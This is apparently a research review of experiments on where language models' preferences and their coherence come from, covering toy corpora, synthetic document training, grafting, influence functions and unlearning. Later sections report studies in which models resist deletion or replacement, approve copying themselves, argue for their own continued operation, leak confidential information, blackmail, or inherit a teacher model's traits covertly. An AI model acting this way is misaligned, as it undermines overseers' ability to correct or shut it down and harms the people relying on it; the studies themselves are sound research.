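- **At least 70 billion.** A group that studies the behaviour of language models holds that the ability to report on one's own internal states appears only above a threshold, with 70 billion as the absolute minimum. A reply says that this number is one member's view rather than the group's consensus.

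The proposers side with the last group, largely from experience. They say that models with 7 billion parameters sometimes miss obvious things and seem to work one sentence at a time, models with about 32 billion miss only subtle things, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 almost always understands what is going on. They admit that modern 7-billion-parameter models beat GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, on most tests, but suspect that newer models have seen some of the test questions. These are impressions, and nobody in the discussion offers a measurement of the threshold.

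The threshold for introspection may have little to do with preferences, since a model doesn't need to examine its own thoughts to pick between a kayak and a parrot. The results for Qwen3.5-9B in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* suggest that a finished assistant with 9 billion parameters can have preferences coherent enough that their coherence could fall substantially.

Other small models do worse. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models on choices between gambles and found substantial evidence of inconsistency in 11 cases, 7 of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. That model is nearly the same size as Qwen3.5-9B, so parameter count can't be the whole explanation, though the two studies used different tests. Commercial developers train small models on many trillions of tokens and often on the output of larger models.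 An academic team with a modest budget would probably get a less decisive model of the same size, as Nutter and colleagues did.

The suggestion to start from a required ability seems the most useful here, because the ability is easy to state. The unfiltered model must have firm preferences with few cycles. Experimenters can check this before paying for the other arms by training one full-corpus model for about $55,000 and scoring it after post-training. If its decisiveness is around 0.2, they should train on more text or use a larger model before filtering anything. They might also find a suitable model among those that other teams have released.

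### A model that learned only arithmetic

Researchers can write a corpus without preferences instead of filtering preferences out of web text. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) did something close to this in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*. They trained Arithmetic-GPT, a model with about 10 million parameters, on a corpus that contained no words, only a million equations such as "0.5*100=+50". These are the sums a rational gambler would do, multiplying each prize by its probability.

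They tested whether such a model contained information about how people choose. They fed it the arithmetic behind thousands of gambles and delayed payments that people had faced in earlier experiments, and recorded the model's internal activity. They then used regression to predict from that activity how often people had picked each option. The table gives the share of the variation in human choices that each method explained, for one large set of gambles and one set of choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones.

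| Source of the prediction | Gambles | Delayed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic mix of numbers | 70.8% | 67.8% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, all numbers equally common | 69.3% | 64.0% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic mix, answers replaced by a random plus or minus sign | 61.4% | 60.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT before any training | 21.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, given the same equations | 63.6% | 69.3% |
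| Standard psychological theory | 51.5% | 53.4% |

The small model did better than theories psychologists designed for the purpose, and about as well as a language model 7,000 times its size. Its internal activity also showed some familiar human distortions when it was trained on a realistic mix of numbers. For example, it represented losses more steeply than gains of the same size, and moderate probabilities as more alike than extreme ones.

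This is real evidence about choice patterns from a corpus without preference text, but it is weaker evidence about preferences than it first appears. Arithmetic-GPT never chose anything. The regression learned the link between the model's activity and the choices from human data. It also had 960 numbers for each problem, which left a lot of room to find a fit, though Zhu and colleagues adjusted their scores for this and ran a cross-validation check.

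The model in the random-signs row could not learn correct answers from its equations, yet it kept most of the improvement over the untrained model on both sets in the table. On a smaller set of gambles, most of that improvement disappeared. So learning to calculate helps, but part of the fit seems to come just from familiarity with the numbers.

Even this corpus was not entirely free of human choices. To make the numbers realistic, Zhu and colleagues matched the prize sizes to payments from British bank accounts, which record what people bought, and the probabilities to the phrases English speakers use for likelihood. The human-like distortions appeared clearly only with this realistic mix. A model can learn something about human behaviour just from how often each number occurs in its corpus, and no filter for preference-laden text would remove that information.

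Nobody appears to have followed this up by training a model on a corpus without preference text and then letting it choose for itself. A related paper, *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), trained an existing language model to predict human gambles by reasoning in words. In a control run, the researchers replaced the human choices with those of a program that always took the option with the higher expected value. The model soon learned to calculate and compare expected values, but it still sometimes mentioned people's dislike of risk, even though this no longer explained any of the choices. The paper suggests that hints in the prompt caused this. Pretraining on ordinary text could be another reason.

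*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) controls the goods instead of the corpus. Its prompts described two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tanas, to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. The currencies were worth exactly the same, and the prompts varied in what they said about people's choices between them. No model can have read reviews of these currencies, because they are invented. But these models had already learned from the web how people treat money, so an experiment with invented goods also needs an invented corpus.

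### A toy corpus in full

The proposed design below uses a small artificial world in which the experimenters know every preference, so they can vary how consistent the people in the corpus are while keeping everything else fixed.

The world has 100 goods with made-up names, such as the dax and the wug. Each good has a utility, a number that only the experimenters know. The corpus contains plain factual sentences ("The dax weighs 40 grams") and sentences about choices ("Mira was offered a dax and a wug and took the dax"). A tenth of the choice sentences are in the first person, so that the experimenters can later ask the model to complete "I was offered a dax and a wug and took the". A simple program writes all the sentences and names each good first in half of the choice sentences that include it.

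Consistent people choose according to the utilities, with some noise. A common formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses to generate artificial choices from a hidden reward:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

Here u is the utility of each good. If the dax has a utility of 2 and the wug has 1, a consistent person takes the dax 73% of the time.

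Inconsistent people are just as firm, but their choices don't fit a ranking. The experimenters toss a coin once for each pair of goods, and the result applies to all inconsistent people. If it lands heads, they choose as everyone else does, and if tails, they reverse the choice and take the wug 73% of the time.

The experimenters then write five corpora, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the people are inconsistent. A model that copied the overall pattern of choices perfectly would get the following scores, assuming that a consistent person's decisiveness is 0.60:

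| Share of inconsistent people | Decisiveness | Cycle rate, majority choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.30 | Half the pairs are tied |
| 75% | 0.45 | 25% |
| 100% | 0.60 | 25% |

When fewer than 50% of people are inconsistent, the consistent people outvote them on every pair, so there are no cycles. Above 50%, the reversed choices win on about half the pairs, and the cycle rate jumps to the rate expected from coin tosses. Decisiveness is the same at both ends of the range.

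A perfect copier only gives us information about the pairs in its corpus, though. To find out what a model does without an example to copy, the experimenters divide the goods into ten groups of ten and leave out of the corpus any choice between two goods in the same group. This holds out 450 pairs and leaves 4,500 in the corpus. The held-out pairs form 1,200 complete triples, enough to measure a cycle rate.

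*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a similar test on small game-playing agents. After each agent had learned to walk towards a single object, the researchers offered it pairs of objects it had never seen together. They split the results into four parts, fitted a score for each object on three, and checked whether the scores predicted the agent's choices in the fourth, a check that would also work here.

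The held-out pairs are where the explanations differ:

| Source of coherence | Only consistent people in the corpus | Only inconsistent people in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Reading consistent choices | Held-out choices follow the hidden utilities | Held-out choices are close to even, or form cycles |
| A general tendency to score things on one scale | Held-out choices follow the hidden utilities | Held-out choices still fit one ranking |
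| Post-training | No ranking until post-training | No ranking until post-training |
| Test format | A ranking in one question format but not in others | A ranking in one question format but not in others |

The second row is a version of the competence explanation. When everyone in the corpus is inconsistent, no real ranking exists, but some goods will still win more often than others by luck. Each good meets 90 others in the corpus and should be the usual winner against about 45 of them, give or take five. A model that summarises each good with a single number would prefer the lucky ones, and its held-out choices would be orderly even though the choices in the corpus were not. This result would be good evidence that next-token training can produce coherence by itself.

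The experimenters could test the post-training explanation by adding 20 goods that appear only in factual sentences, fine-tuning every model on a consistent ranking of those 20, and checking whether its choices among the original 100 become more consistent. They could test the explanation based on AI text by writing one more corpus in which all the people choose inconsistently but 1% of the sentences describe machines that choose consistently. If the model chose consistently only when told in the prompt that it was a machine, it would have learned to do so from the sentences about machines.

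Experimenters can also use the toy world to test whether factual comparisons teach a model to rank things in general, which is impossible with web text. They can include comparisons of weight in one version of the corpus and leave them all out of another.

A second version of the corpus should give each inconsistent person a separate set of coin tosses, so that their reversals cancel out. If 90% of people were inconsistent in this way, the overall pattern would still follow the utilities, with a tenth of the strength and no cycles. A model that averages over many inconsistent people could therefore be more consistent than nearly all of them. In the full experiment's arm with inconsistent choices, the trained model may just become less decisive, and its cycle rate may not rise, unless the rewritten reviews all contradict themselves in the same direction.

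Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, have shown that experiments like this are practical, and that changing the share of one kind of example in a toy corpus can measurably affect a model's later behaviour. They pretrained GPT-2-small, which has about 124 million parameters, on artificial worlds. Each question in those worlds had two acceptable answers, one of which they labelled misaligned, and they varied how often that answer appeared in pretraining. When they later fine-tuned the model to give the misaligned answer in one narrow setting, it also began giving misaligned answers in other settings. For a hard task, this behaviour spread more widely if the model had seen more misaligned examples in pretraining.

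With about 500 sentences for each pair and several times as many factual sentences, the toy corpus would have around 120 million tokens. Training a model the size of GPT-2-small on it for ten epochs would take less than one H100 hour by the rule, and perhaps ten hours in practice. Training on five such corpora with ten seeds each would cost under $1,500.

A positive result would show what next-token training can do in a world with 100 goods and no reasons for liking any of them, whereas people on the web explain their choices, change their minds and disagree about what the options are. The toy experiment couldn't measure how much of a real model's coherence comes from reviews, but it could rule out some explanations before anyone spends a million dollars on a larger experiment.

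### Contamination from machine-written text

A language model that generates training text might pass on its own preferences, whereas a program that fills in templates has none to pass on. This risk applies to the arms with rewritten text and to the documents about AI that Tice and colleagues used, which came from six models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two versions of OLMo.

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained on another model's text can pick up that model's preferences even when the text has nothing to do with them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Askin and colleagues give the example of a teacher model that preferred owls and generated sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those sequences came to prefer owls too.

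Askin and colleagues tested whether the effect comes from the text or from the teacher. They had the student write its own answers while the teacher only rated how likely each word was. Students still picked up the teacher's misbehaviour, more strongly than when they imitated its text. With the teacher held fixed, changing the text changed how much misbehaviour the student acquired, while the teacher determined where it appeared most. Post-training in a filtering experiment therefore shouldn't use an existing assistant as a teacher, even one that writes none of the training data.

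Filtering may not solve the problem. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an AI agent using software tools, some of which included harmful actions such as slowing down another program. She fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these records and then tested whether it would leak confidential information in an unrelated scenario. She repeated this with several other sets of records:

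| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| A public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Records that were harmless from the start did less damage, and the amount of damage depended on which model had written them. Dixit concludes that the tendency is spread through the whole record, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order of the steps, so deleting the harmful steps does not remove it.

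The finding is suggestive, but the experiment used only one model and one version of the leaking scenario, and the other tests of scheming found no effect. Gaps left by the deleted steps might also have taught the model something. For preference experiments, the finding is most relevant to machine-written stories. If a language model writes a story full of people who want things, and a filter then deletes the passages that express those wants, the remaining text may not be equivalent to a story written without them.

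It is also uncertain whether any of this applies to pretraining. Askin and colleagues and Dixit both fine-tuned finished assistants with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that this method causes the effect Cloud and colleagues found. If so, the effect should be absent in pretraining, which adjusts every weight. This explanation is hard to test on GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, the models in which the effect is most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. According to Dixit, the original effect also required the teacher and student to share a base model, which a newly pretrained model wouldn't share with any teacher. But she cites later work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between unrelated models and survived a complete rewording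 of the text.

The precautions are cheap enough to take anyway. For the arms with rewritten text, the experimenters could have two unrelated language models each rewrite half of the passages, train a small model on each half, and check whether the two small models favour different outcomes. For the web text, they could use an older crawl. C4, one of the corpora in *DataDecide*, dates from April 2019, before language models wrote much of the web. It also contains far less discussion of AI assistants, so the AI-goal filter would have less to remove. However, C4 is too small to supply 500 billion tokens without repeats. It also contains nothing from the past seven years, so the experimenters would have to drop questions about recent events or technology from the list of outcomes.

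## Changing a trained model instead of pretraining a new one

One way to make the experiment affordable is to train a small model on a toy corpus. Another is to take a large pretrained model and either train it further on new text or trace its preferences back to the text it was trained on. Either costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining the model would. The drawback is that the model's pretraining data already included the reviews, novels and arguments that a filter would have removed.

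### Synthetic document training

In synthetic document training, researchers write a description of a fact, value or behaviour that they want a target model to learn. A language model then writes thousands of documents, such as news stories, evaluation reports and business letters, as if the description were true. Finally, the researchers train the target model to predict these documents token by token, as in pretraining.

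Nutter and colleagues used four sets of such documents from AuditBench, about the fictional assistant PRISM-4. The set in which PRISM-4 cares strongly about animal welfare has about 40,000 documents and 13.6 million tokens. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on this set takes about one H100 hour by the 6ND rule, compared with 20,000 hours for each model that Tice and colleagues pretrained.

To find out how the documents would affect a model as part of its training corpus, researchers would ideally mix them into pretraining or midtraining. But they would then have to repeat post-training for every version of the documents before they could test the finished assistant. Most therefore train the finished assistant on the documents directly.

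The Arcadia team found that this shortcut lowers decisiveness. It can also make a model less sure about what is real. Nutter and colleagues asked models whether various people, companies and objects were real. The released Qwen3-14B assistant gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, a company in *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance. After direct training on the PRISM-4 documents, those chances averaged 55% and 53%. A model this unsure about what exists may also give odd answers about which outcomes it prefers.

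*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a subtler problem. It compared 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents, with their originals. The average difference in internal activity on the first five tokens of random web text often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers amplified this difference in a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to describe a method for baking cakes.

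This kind of priming could look like a preference in a preference test. If the documents make animals more prominent in everything a model writes, the model may pick outcomes that mention animals for that reason alone. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the documents removed most of the traces, but in some cases the model then learned the intended content less well.

### Grafting

Nutter and colleagues propose a way to avoid much of the damage, which they call grafting. They train the base model on the documents, record how its weights change, and add that change to the weights of the finished assistant:

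$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here θ stands for a model's weights and Δ for the change learned from the documents. The right-hand side resembles midtraining because it starts with the base model, adds the change learned from the documents, and then adds the change from post-training. In a real midtraining run, post-training would start from slightly different weights and so would change them differently. Grafting assumes that this difference is small.

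The table gives decisiveness for the released assistants, for copies trained on the documents directly, and for grafted copies:

| Model | What the documents taught | Untouched | Trained directly | Grafted | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Four odd habits, one per copy | 0.653 | 0.334 | 0.445 | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Four odd habits, one per copy | 0.848 | 0.416 | 0.733 | 73% |
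| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Concern for animal welfare | 0.677 | 0.568 | 0.634 | 61% |
| Qwen3-14B | Five false facts, one per copy | 0.653 | 0.306 | 0.601 | 85% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, so the method isn't limited to small models, but that row comes from one habit and one training run.

A grafted model might keep its decisiveness just because it has learned less from the documents. This is a serious worry for Llama. On a 100-point scale of how strongly a model showed its habit, the untouched model averaged 27, the grafted copies 43 and the directly trained copies 75. The false facts allow a fairer comparison. Nutter and colleagues stopped direct training as soon as a copy's belief in the false claims roughly matched the grafted copy's. The directly trained copy's decisiveness was still only 0.331, compared with 0.601 for the grafted one, so weaker learning doesn't explain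 the difference, at least in this case.

They also tested whether any earlier version of a model would work as the starting point. They trained OLMo-3-32B on the animal-welfare documents at several stages and added each resulting change to the final Instruct assistant, whose decisiveness was 0.613 beforehand. Decisiveness was 0.634 with the change learned before post-training, but between 0.319 and 0.442 with changes learned after post-training had begun. The Think version showed the same pattern.

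### Comparison with a real midtraining run

Nutter and colleagues checked grafting against the process it imitates. They compared the Qwen3-14B model they had midtrained on the animal-welfare documents, and its control, with grafted and directly trained versions of the control.

| Measure | Control | Midtrained | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
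| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82% | 92% | 65% | 3% |
| Strength of the animal-welfare habit, out of 100 | 29 | 46 | 72 | 66 |

Grafting came closer to midtraining than direct training did on the first two measures, although the decisiveness scores are weak evidence because the control's own score was so low. Grafting was worse than midtraining at preserving the model's ability to tell what is real. The midtrained model recognised made-up names almost as well as the control, while grafting avoided only about a third of the damage that direct training caused.

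The habit was much stronger in the grafted model than in the midtrained one, probably because no post-training came afterwards to weaken it. The difference was more pronounced in the Nemotron models, where reinforcement learning had left the midtrained model with a blackmail rate of 32.5%, compared with 0.2% for the graft. A graft can therefore suggest which way some text would shift a model's preferences, but not how much of that shift would remain in a normally trained assistant.

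### Whether post-training creates coherence

Nutter and colleagues hypothesise that direct training damages the model by interfering with the post-training that made it coherent. The comparison supports the claim about interference, because the two methods used the same documents and training objective and differed only in their starting point. The damage therefore seems to depend on disturbing something that post-training put in place.

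But that something might be the ability to express a ranking rather than the coherence of the ranking itself. A model could form a fairly consistent ranking during pretraining, and post-training could teach it to express that ranking when a question requires a single-letter answer. Disrupting this ability would lower decisiveness even if the ranking remained intact. Telling the two apart would require scores for the base models, but the grafting experiments measured only finished assistants.

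A result in the appendix suggests that training on conversations can do this damage too. Nutter and colleagues trained some of the Llama models further on example conversations, to teach them to hide their habits. Decisiveness in the grafted models fell from 0.733 to 0.448, below the 0.526 of the models that had learned the documents directly. Post-training normally uses conversations, so the cause may be narrow training of any kind on top of a finished assistant. That fits the idea of interference but doesn't explain where the coherence first came from.

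Another experiment suggests that pretraining supplies at least the content of a model's preferences. Training an assistant on bad medical advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on such advice and transferred the resulting change to the assistant. At normal strength, almost none of the assistant's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. At three times the strength, 15.8% were, about the same as the 15.0% after training the assistant directly. They conclude that the base model already contains what it needs to generalise from bad advice to broader misbehaviour. The need for triple strength complicates that conclusion, but it's hard to see how the transfer could have worked at all if only post-training supplied the tendency.

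Grafting could test the imitation account more directly. Experimenters could write two sets of documents about the same people and goods, one in which each person chooses consistently and one in which they don't. They would train a separate copy of the base model on each set, then graft each change onto its own copy of the same assistant. If the two assistants had different cycle rates on unrelated outcomes, that would show that training on descriptions of consistent or inconsistent choosers can change how coherent a model's preferences are. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, since a few million tokens may have little effect on a model already trained on trillions.

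### Preferences that the training text never states

If models get their preferences from text about wanting things, training a model on text that doesn't mention wanting anything shouldn't give it new preferences. Hao and Ho (2026) tested something close to this in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They taught finished assistants different answers to what the word "I" refers to, then checked whether the models made different choices.

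Hao and Ho defined a model in five ways, as its weights, the process currently running, its whole family of past and future versions, its goal, or its preferences. Each definition came with rules about when the model would continue to exist and when it would end. A model that is its weights, for example, ends when no copy of them exists anywhere. For each definition, they put together 1,200 short dialogues meant to state it without expressing any preference, intention or value judgement. They wrote 100 questions themselves, Claude Opus 5 paraphrased them, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the replies. Opus 5 then checked every question and reply for violations. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open-weight assistants, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B, on each set, which gave 25 versions.

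In the main test, an operator proposed to delete or replace one thing, such as the model's weights, and left the decision to the model. The operator's message said that either option would meet the team's requirements. The table shows how often the models refused, averaged over the five assistants from the per-model rates in the paper's appendix:

| What the operator would end | Untouched models | Versions that identify with it | The other four versions |
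|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| The running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| The model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| The goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| The preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

The paper's main text reports that refusals rose by 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 points compared with the untouched models. But the per-model rates show rises of 18, 32 and 43 points for the first three rows, no change for goals and a fall of 6 points for preferences. The published figures are much closer to the gap between the last two columns, so the paper seems to have mislabelled a comparison between trained versions as a comparison with the untouched models.

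The untouched models already refused almost every proposal to replace their preferences. Training made most versions more willing to accept such changes, except where the change threatened what they identified with. For goals and preferences, the new self-description mostly preserved resistance that was already there, but it did raise resistance to ending the process or the model family. The averages for the untouched models are rough because gpt-oss refused to answer most of these questions, and Hao and Ho excluded those replies. For the weights, only 9 of gpt-oss's 64 replies counted.

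The changes in other tests are harder to explain as old preferences surviving. When models chose what to carry over to a second deployment, the untouched ones put their exact weights first 5% of the time, and the versions that identified with their weights did so 90% of the time. Four of the untouched models almost never approved a proposal to make an extra copy of themselves, but the versions of those four that identified with their weights approved it between 28% and 94% of the time. Gemma's approval instead fell from 69% to 9%.

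The dialogues included a fact about what would count as ending, but no claim that continuing to exist is good. The models still acted as if ending were something to avoid. That attitude must have come from somewhere else, possibly pretraining or ordinary post-training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can acquire a new preference without reading it, by combining a new fact with a disposition it already has, but not that preferences can arise in a model that has never read about any.

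The training data may also have included some expressions of wanting, because each assistant wrote its own reasoning for the training examples, and the check that Hao and Ho describe covered only the questions and answers. The study used one training seed and tested only hypothetical choices. It measured how often models made particular choices, not whether those choices were consistent with a single ranking.

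In *The Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models to claim to be conscious. According to Hao and Ho's summary, the models then expressed connected preferences about shutdown, deletion of their weights, memory, monitoring and autonomy. Chua and colleagues remark that these new preferences may come from the pretraining data. This is plausible, since stories about conscious machines often feature machines that don't want to be switched off. A model trained to describe itself as conscious might also adopt the other traits of these characters.

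Experimenters could check this by giving the filtered model from Tice and colleagues and the unfiltered model the same training on what "I" refers to, or on claiming to be conscious. If both models learned the new self-description equally well but only the unfiltered one began to resist deletion, that would be good evidence that text about AI supplied the preference. If both resisted, the preference could come from human writing about death and survival, which the filter left in place, or from post-training. The experiment would need no new pretraining, but nobody appears to have tried it.

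### Training data with and without a personal stake

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, varied how openly the training text expressed a want. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on answers in which an assistant argues for its own continued operation. GPT-4.1 wrote a first version of each answer, then a second that made the assistant's reasons for wanting to continue more explicit. A third version removed the assistant's personal stake but kept the practical recommendation.

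An auditor model then talked to each trained model in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and a judge scored how strongly the trained model tried to preserve itself. Models trained on the explicit version scored highest overall. In one scenario, the model worked as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user kept asking for a short incident note, but the model trained on explicit reasons recommended keeping itself available throughout the migration.

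This suggests that a first-person stake makes the behaviour spread further, but the control is weak. The version without the stake still argued against shutdown, on the grounds that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work, so the experiment compares two kinds of argument for the same conclusion. A fair control would describe the same events without recommending anything.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows why neutral controls matter. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then checked whether it also boxed answers to other questions. When trained on the examples alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each training answer began with a statement that the model always boxes its answers, the rate was 94.5%. But an irrelevant opening statement, that the question came from a larger set, also raised the rate,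 to 62.5%. They have no explanation for this. Without this control, a researcher would have attributed the whole increase to the meaning of the first statement.

They also found that a model's loss of accuracy depends on which model wrote the training text. When GPT-4.1 made the reasons more explicit, the trained model lost more accuracy on hard science questions than when Qwen3.5-4B rewrote the same answers itself. The GPT-4.1 text also taught the behaviour more strongly. Documents with different authors could therefore produce different preferences and different losses of accuracy, even if they covered the same material.

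### Influence functions

Instead of adding text, researchers can start from an answer and ask which training documents made it more likely. Deleting each document in turn and retraining would settle this, but it is impossibly expensive. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Here f is the quantity the researchers want to explain, such as how strongly the model favours the kayak over the parrot, and L(z, θ) is the loss on document z of a model with weights θ. Each ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would most quickly raise the quantity that follows it. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the current weights, which determines how far one extra document could move them. A positive score means that counting the document slightly more in training would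 raise f.

H has one row and one column for every weight in the model, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation that worked on models with up to 52 billion weights. In one answer they studied, an assistant said it would like to continue existing. The highest-scoring passages for a model with 810 million weights mostly shared phrases with the answer, while those for the largest model were related in meaning and dealt with subjects such as survival and humanlike feelings in AI. This fits the view that stories supply some of a model's preferences, although the search covered only part of the corpus.

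A coherence study would need a different f. One option is the probability that a model's choices form a cycle, which Nutter and colleagues calculate for sets of three outcomes. For outcomes x, y and z it is

$$P(\text{cycle}) = p_{xy}\,p_{yz}\,p_{zx} + p_{yx}\,p_{zy}\,p_{xz}$$

Here p_xy is the probability of choosing x over y, and the two terms cover the two directions in which a cycle can run. The expression changes smoothly with the weights, so the influence formula could rank documents by how much they reduce cycles. This would be simplest on a base model, because an assistant's weights also depend on its post-training data. But if the base model always picks the first option, the ranking would identify the documents that taught it to do that.

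The scores can also miss the documents with the largest combined effect. If a million reviews all show that people like quiet hotels, giving any one of them more weight barely changes the model, so each gets a low score. Deleting all of them could still change the model a lot, and a formula for small changes predicts the effect of such a large deletion poorly. Only retraining without the top-scoring documents, as Dai and colleagues did for grammar, would show the real effect. On a large model, that would take as much compute as the pretraining run that influence functions are meant to avoid.

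### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove something from a model that has already learned it. In a common version, researchers train the model to do worse on a set of text it should forget while keeping its performance on other text:

$$L = L_{\text{keep}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}$$

The number λ sets how strongly the training pushes the model to forget. To imitate the filtering experiment, the researchers would train the model to forget preference-laden text and then measure coherence.

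The main objection to unlearning is that it removes facts more readily than concepts. Someone who wants a model to forget a fact about a virus can list the questions that depend on it and confirm that the model now gets them wrong. There is no such list for the concept of preferring, because a model uses it to predict things as different as what a customer will order, why a character leaves home and how a court will divide an estate. Light training may stop the model from writing sentences like "I prefer tea" without removing the concept. Heavier training will make the model worse at predicting almost anything people do.

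Knowledge that seems to be gone may also only be suppressed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on text about biological threats. Models pretrained without such text resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models given existing safeguards after pretraining. If an unlearned model recovers its coherence after training on a few hundred unrelated examples, it probably never lost its ranking.

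A variant of grafting is to learn a weight change from text that expresses preferences and subtract it from the model. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2023) showed that subtracting a change learned from toxic text makes a model write toxic text less often. The same objection applies, because the change would also contain much of what the text teaches about hotels and kayaks. Subtracting a change learned from text about the weather would be a sensible control.

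Even perfect unlearning would only test what a trained model still relies on, while filtering tests what the model needed in its pretraining data. For example, a model might need reviews and novels to learn how to rank outcomes, and then keep that ability after losing everything specific it learned from them. Its preferences would stay coherent after unlearning, even though they would not have become coherent if those texts had been filtered out.

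### What each substitute can establish

| Method | What it can establish | Main artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Training an assistant directly on synthetic documents | Sufficiency, in a model that has already read the web | Large loss of decisiveness, and confusion about what is real |
| Grafting | The same, with less damage | Effects can be stronger or weaker than in a normally trained model |
| Midtraining on the documents, then new post-training | Sufficiency under more realistic conditions | Modest post-training may leave too little decisiveness to measure |
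| Training on statements that contain no preferences | Sufficiency of a new self-description, combined with existing dispositions | Changes in how readily the model approves proposals of any kind |
| Influence functions | Association, or necessity if researchers retrain without the top documents | Low scores for documents that have many near-duplicates |
| Unlearning | Necessity for the finished model's choices, but not for learning to make them | Damage to related abilities, and knowledge that is suppressed but not removed |
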